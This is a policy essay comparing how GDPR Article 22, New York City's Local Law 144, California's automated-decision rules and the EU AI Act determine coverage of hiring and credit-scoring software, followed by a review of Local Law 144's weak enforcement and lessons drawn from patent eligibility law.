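Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruiting "without any human intervention," so rejecting a job applicant is clearly serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

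Under guidelines that European privacy regulators adopted in 2018, a company can't escape Article 22 just by having someone sign every decision, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow that. The guidelines require the person who signs to have the authority and ability to change the result. It was less clear how Article 22 applied when one organization calculates a score and another acts on it.

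SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the details secret and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. A court in Wiesbaden noticed that this could leave applicants with no explanation of their scores. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

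The EU's highest court dealt with the gap in December 2023, when it held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on evidence that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases." According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it therefore didn't matter if people at the bank took part. The court did not have to change the meaning of "solely" because it treated the decision as made when SCHUFA produced the score, and no person was involved then. It also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

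In the hiring example, the ranking would probably count as the decision if the manager nearly always approved the top 20. The judges gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether that would change if the manager replaced three or four names each time. The SCHUFA case also involved two companies. An employer that runs its own ranking program can explain the ranking to applicants, so the gap is smaller, though a manager who only clicked "approve" would still fall short of the regulators' guidelines.

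### How much the ranking counts

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" someone's judgment in screening candidates for a job or promotion. The employer must then have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 5, 2023.

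Almost any ranking assists a manager, so much depends on the word "substantially." The department defined the phrase in rules that appear just after the city's car rental rules, in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Subchapter S*. An employer needs an audit only if it does at least one of these things:

- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
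- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way.

The digital rights advocacy group CDT (2022) objected that a draft of this definition was narrower than the statute. The research institute Data & Society (2023) made a similar complaint about a later draft. The department kept the three-part test and narrowed it slightly. The earlier draft also covered employers that used the output to "modify" a conclusion, but the final version mentions only overruling one.

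The law clearly applies when a manager approves the 20 top-ranked candidates without looking at anything else. It also applies if the manager considers work experience but gives the ranking slightly more weight. It doesn't apply if the two get equal weight, and few managers could say which they had done. As *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out, two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties because of how each describes its hiring process.

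### What the reviewer has to do

California's privacy agency tried to solve this problem by specifying what the human has to do. Its rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement." The rule, as Faegre Drinker quotes it, counts a human as involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

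A manager who clicks "approve" without reading anything fails California's test, so the rules apply. They don't apply if the manager understands the ranking, reads the résumés and is free to pick someone else, even if the manager agrees with the program all 20 times. That agreement might still trigger New York's law, because a ranking that persuades the manager every time has probably counted for more than anything else. California's test is easier to check, since an investigator can ask what training the manager had and how long the review took. But employers can satisfy it with a good procedure that changes few results.

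An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions, so it would have covered the careful manager too. The agency dropped those words after heavy lobbying, including from Governor Gavin Newsom. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the agency had also removed references to artificial intelligence. One commenter worried that companies would claim an exemption by calling their software AI. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that uses computation in this way, including AI.

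The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2025) received final state approval on September 22, 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 1, 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. Businesses will generally have to tell people about the decision-making software, explain on request how they used it, and let people opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the software only to judge whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't illegally discriminate.

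### What the software does

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the manager's behavior doesn't affect coverage. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Companies that develop these systems must manage the risks, check their data, keep records and design the software so that a person can oversee it.

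A system on the high-risk list is exempt from these duties if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task." The Act's preamble gives the example of software that spots duplicates among a large number of applications. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them or predict something like their performance at work. The ranking program profiles people, so it is high-risk no matter how carefully the manager reads.

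These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act also has a gap. Suppose the company abandons its program and has its staff write a points system, with two points for a degree, one for each year of experience and minus one for each gap between jobs. A computer adds up the points, and the manager approves the top 20 applications without reading them. This system could easily be unfair, since women who took time off to raise children would lose points. But the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. New York's law doesn't apply either, because the department's rules require the computer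 to have chosen at least some of the inputs or their importance.

| | Manager clicks "approve" | Manager reads the résumés and gives the ranking little weight | Staff's points system, and manager clicks "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Local Law 144 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's rules | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
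| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Probably not covered |

The four laws agree on only some of these cases, though each is supposed to protect people from unfair decisions by machines. Coverage under GDPR and the California rules depends more on whether a person was really in charge, while coverage under the AI Act depends more on how the software reaches its answers. New York's law applies only if an employer uses a certain kind of software and relies on it to a certain degree, so employers can avoid the law in two ways.

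### Local Law 144 in practice

*Null Compliance*, a study by researchers at Cornell and elsewhere, examined Local Law 144 when it had been in force for about four months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for disclosures by 391 employers, much as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

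The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit might not use such software, might give it little weight, or might be ignoring its duties, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, but no official had checked. One employer said it used the software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs.

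The audits that employers did publish were nearly all favorable. The law uses an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from the department's rules, software selects about 44 percent of Black applicants and 52 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. Only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8.

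The software may have been fair, but employers also had a good reason not to publish bad results. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit any ratio, however low, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. The penalty for a missing audit is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

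The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reported in December 2025 on the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the results. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 percent of the calls about hiring software never reached the department.

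Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, note that all 32 companies in the sample had already published bias audits. They work for a consultancy that sells such audits, but the makeup of the sample weakens the case for alarm about employers outside the law as much as it strengthens it. The sample left out companies that had decided the law didn't cover them, so the comptroller's figures measure only how well the department supervised employers that had come forward.

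In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the department, had told the City Council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new money to enforce the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said it had received few complaints. Few would be expected if most calls went astray and job seekers rarely knew that software had ranked them. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare, and said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations.

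Enforcement may now get tougher. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026 and has a larger budget and a new team of analysts. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make a list of their hiring software. If the number of published audits rises sharply under Levine, weak enforcement was probably the main problem. If employers keep saying the law doesn't apply, the problem is more likely the definition.

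Other lawmakers are already copying the 2021 definition. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* reuses it in ordering research on how such tools affect employees. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 and draws on New York's. It covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. This test avoids comparing the software with every other criterion, but employers have to judge what is substantial.

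### Why the comparison with patents is limited

Patent judges have spent decades deciding what a computer adds to a human practice, and people who draft AI laws could learn from their mistakes. But the two fields differ in purpose and in who benefits from each answer. The developer of a hiring program has reason to argue to the Patent Office that its software ranks applicants in a way no recruiter ever has, while the employers who buy it have reason to argue to New York City that it only helps recruiters do their usual job.

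Both accounts could be true, as they were of USAA's check deposit app. They matter in patent law because the applicant is asking for a reward, and judges want to know whether the applicant contributed something new. A regulator wants to know whether a harm has changed. Software with nothing new in it can cause a new harm if enough employers buy it, while a new invention can be harmless. Four lessons from patents look useful for AI statutes, but each needs adjusting because regulators are concerned with harm rather than novelty.

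### The gate and the merits

One lesson from patent eligibility law is that a law should settle which cases it covers before it takes up the difficult question. The European Patent Office follows this order by applying its COMVIK filter only when it assesses inventive step, while American judges have to decide at the start whether a claim is abstract.

New York's definition of hiring software includes the hardest question, which is how far the software influenced the manager. An employer that concludes it had little influence doesn't have to tell applicants that the software exists. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions. The law defines AI very broadly, so the harder question is whether the software had that effect. An employer whose software favors men therefore gains little by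 pointing out that a manager also read the résumés.

The AI Act is somewhere in between. It defines AI systems broadly but has an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. A developer that thinks its hiring software qualifies makes that assessment itself and keeps a record of its reasons.

The comparison with patent eligibility fails because patent applicants want their inventions to qualify, while companies want to fall outside AI laws. Even when an invention is eligible, an examiner has to consider the merits before the Office will grant a patent. A company covered by a broad AI law might never deal with an official, so leaving the hard question to a later stage helps only if someone is there to raise it. In Illinois that person may be a rejected job applicant, who first has to learn that the employer used AI. The state has drafted detailed rules on how employers must give notice, but it had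 not finished them by June 2026.

A broad definition also creates a heavier burden in regulation than in patent law. Patent applicants pay fees to have their claims examined, while a broad AI law can impose paperwork on a bakery that uses scheduling software. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that bills before New York's City Council define terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" so broadly that they could cover routine office software. The objection is fair if every covered business has to pay for an audit, but much weaker if most only have to tell people that they use the software and keep its results for a few years, with audits reserved for the software that most influences who gets a job.

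### What counts as the decision

American patent judges have never settled how broadly to describe the old practice that a computer has taken over, a problem Justice Stevens raised in *Bilski*. The word "decision" raises the same problem in AI statutes. SCHUFA's lawyers described a loan decision as the lender's final step, while the judges described it as largely made by the time the lender saw the score. An employer could similarly describe a hiring decision as a manager's final choice among three interviewed candidates, even though software had already screened out 380 other applicants.

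New York's lawmakers handled this well in Local Law 144. The statute defines an employment decision as screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion, so it applies before the final interview. The department's rules give the example of an employer that uses software only to screen résumés at an early stage and still needs an audit. The law had other problems, but this part probably confused few employers.

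The AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks is less precise. Suppose a delivery company's software sets aside any application that doesn't mention a driving license. This could be a narrow procedural task, like putting documents into folders, but it could also be filtering job applications, which the Act lists as high-risk. If the software only looks for the word "license," it probably isn't evaluating anyone, but an applicant who wrote "I drive a van for a living" would still lose the chance at the job.

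This lesson carries over better than the others, and legislators can apply it more easily than judges can. Nobody can list in advance the practices that inventors will computerize, so patent judges have to describe each one as it comes. A legislature that regulates hiring already knows the stages, from advertising the job to making an offer, and can name the ones it wants to cover. The AI Act's list even includes software that decides who sees a job advertisement, a stage that few people would have called a hiring decision twenty years ago. But a list goes out of date. If AI agents begin approaching people who never applied, New York's rules may not protect those people, because the rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position.

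### Speed and scale

Congress has not stated whether a computer's speed makes a patent claim eligible, so Recentive's lawyers had to argue the point in court. An AI statute should specify whether speed matters, but none of the four trigger definitions mentions how fast a system works or how many people it evaluates. California's privacy law applies only to businesses above a certain size, but that threshold depends on the size of the business rather than on what its software does.

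The number of people can matter a great deal. Suppose ten employers each have a manager who wrongly rejects a certain good candidate 30 percent of the time, and the managers' mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject the candidate is:

> 0.3 × 0.3 × … (ten times) ≈ 0.000006, or about six in a million

Now suppose all ten buy the same ranking program, which makes the same mistake 30 percent of the time, and their managers follow it. If it gives the candidate the same score everywhere, the chance that all ten reject the candidate is 30 percent. Each employer still makes as many mistakes as before. A yearly bias audit would miss the change because it compares groups of applicants and would not show that every employer had rejected the same person.

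Real cases are less extreme, because managers share prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent, and a program may score the same person differently for different jobs. The same software could also remove a bias from ten companies at once. But the example shows how a machine can change a harm even if it does each task no worse than a person would.

Copying the patent answer would be a mistake here. Whether the inventor contributed the speed doesn't matter to a candidate rejected by ten employers, just as who invented the phone didn't matter in *Carpenter*. But the patent cases do show that a statute's silence causes problems, because courts then have to guess whether the legislature cared.

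In addition to the duties on employers, a statute could impose a duty on any vendor whose software ranks more than a set number of applicants a year, such as 100,000. New York City could not easily have done this because, as *Null Compliance* explains, a city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over software companies based elsewhere. A state or the federal government has more reach, though vendors might avoid the threshold by selling the same model under several names.

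### Agencies and courts

Within three months of John Squires's decision in *Desjardins*, the patent appeal board was reversing noticeably more eligibility rejections, while the Federal Circuit continued much as before. Under AI laws, too, agencies are likely to change outcomes sooner than judges do.

In New York, the department narrowed "substantially assist" before it enforced the law against anyone. In California, the agency deleted "substantially facilitate" more than a year before any business had to comply. OQ, by contrast, filed her complaint about SCHUFA in October 2018 and waited more than five years for an answer from the EU's highest court. The AI Act's exemption will probably be clarified sooner, because the Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of which systems are high-risk.

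Agency guidance is more powerful in regulation than in patent law, since fewer people can challenge it. When the Patent Office grants a doubtful patent, the owner may sue a competitor, who then has a strong reason to ask a judge to invalidate it. A New York job seeker who thinks the department defined hiring software too narrowly has no similar opportunity, because Local Law 144 doesn't let job seekers sue over a missing audit, and most would never find out that one was missing. A narrow definition could therefore last for years without any judge considering whether it fits the statute. Employers could challenge a broad definition, because they would know about it and have money at stake.

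The lessons from patent law also depend on an agency applying its own guidance. Patent examiners have to act on every application, so a new manual affects thousands of cases within months. The New York department had written a workbook for investigating hiring software, but the comptroller's staff found that when it judged possible violations, it neither used the workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. The department's definition still had an effect, because employers' lawyers read it and advised their clients accordingly.

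Levine could change that definition by returning to something like the department's first draft, which covered employers that let software "modify" a conclusion, or by adopting the broader reading that CDT preferred. Either change would require a public rulemaking but no vote by the City Council. An employer that had stayed outside the law by giving the ranking and work experience equal weight might then need an audit, even though neither its software nor the statute had changed.
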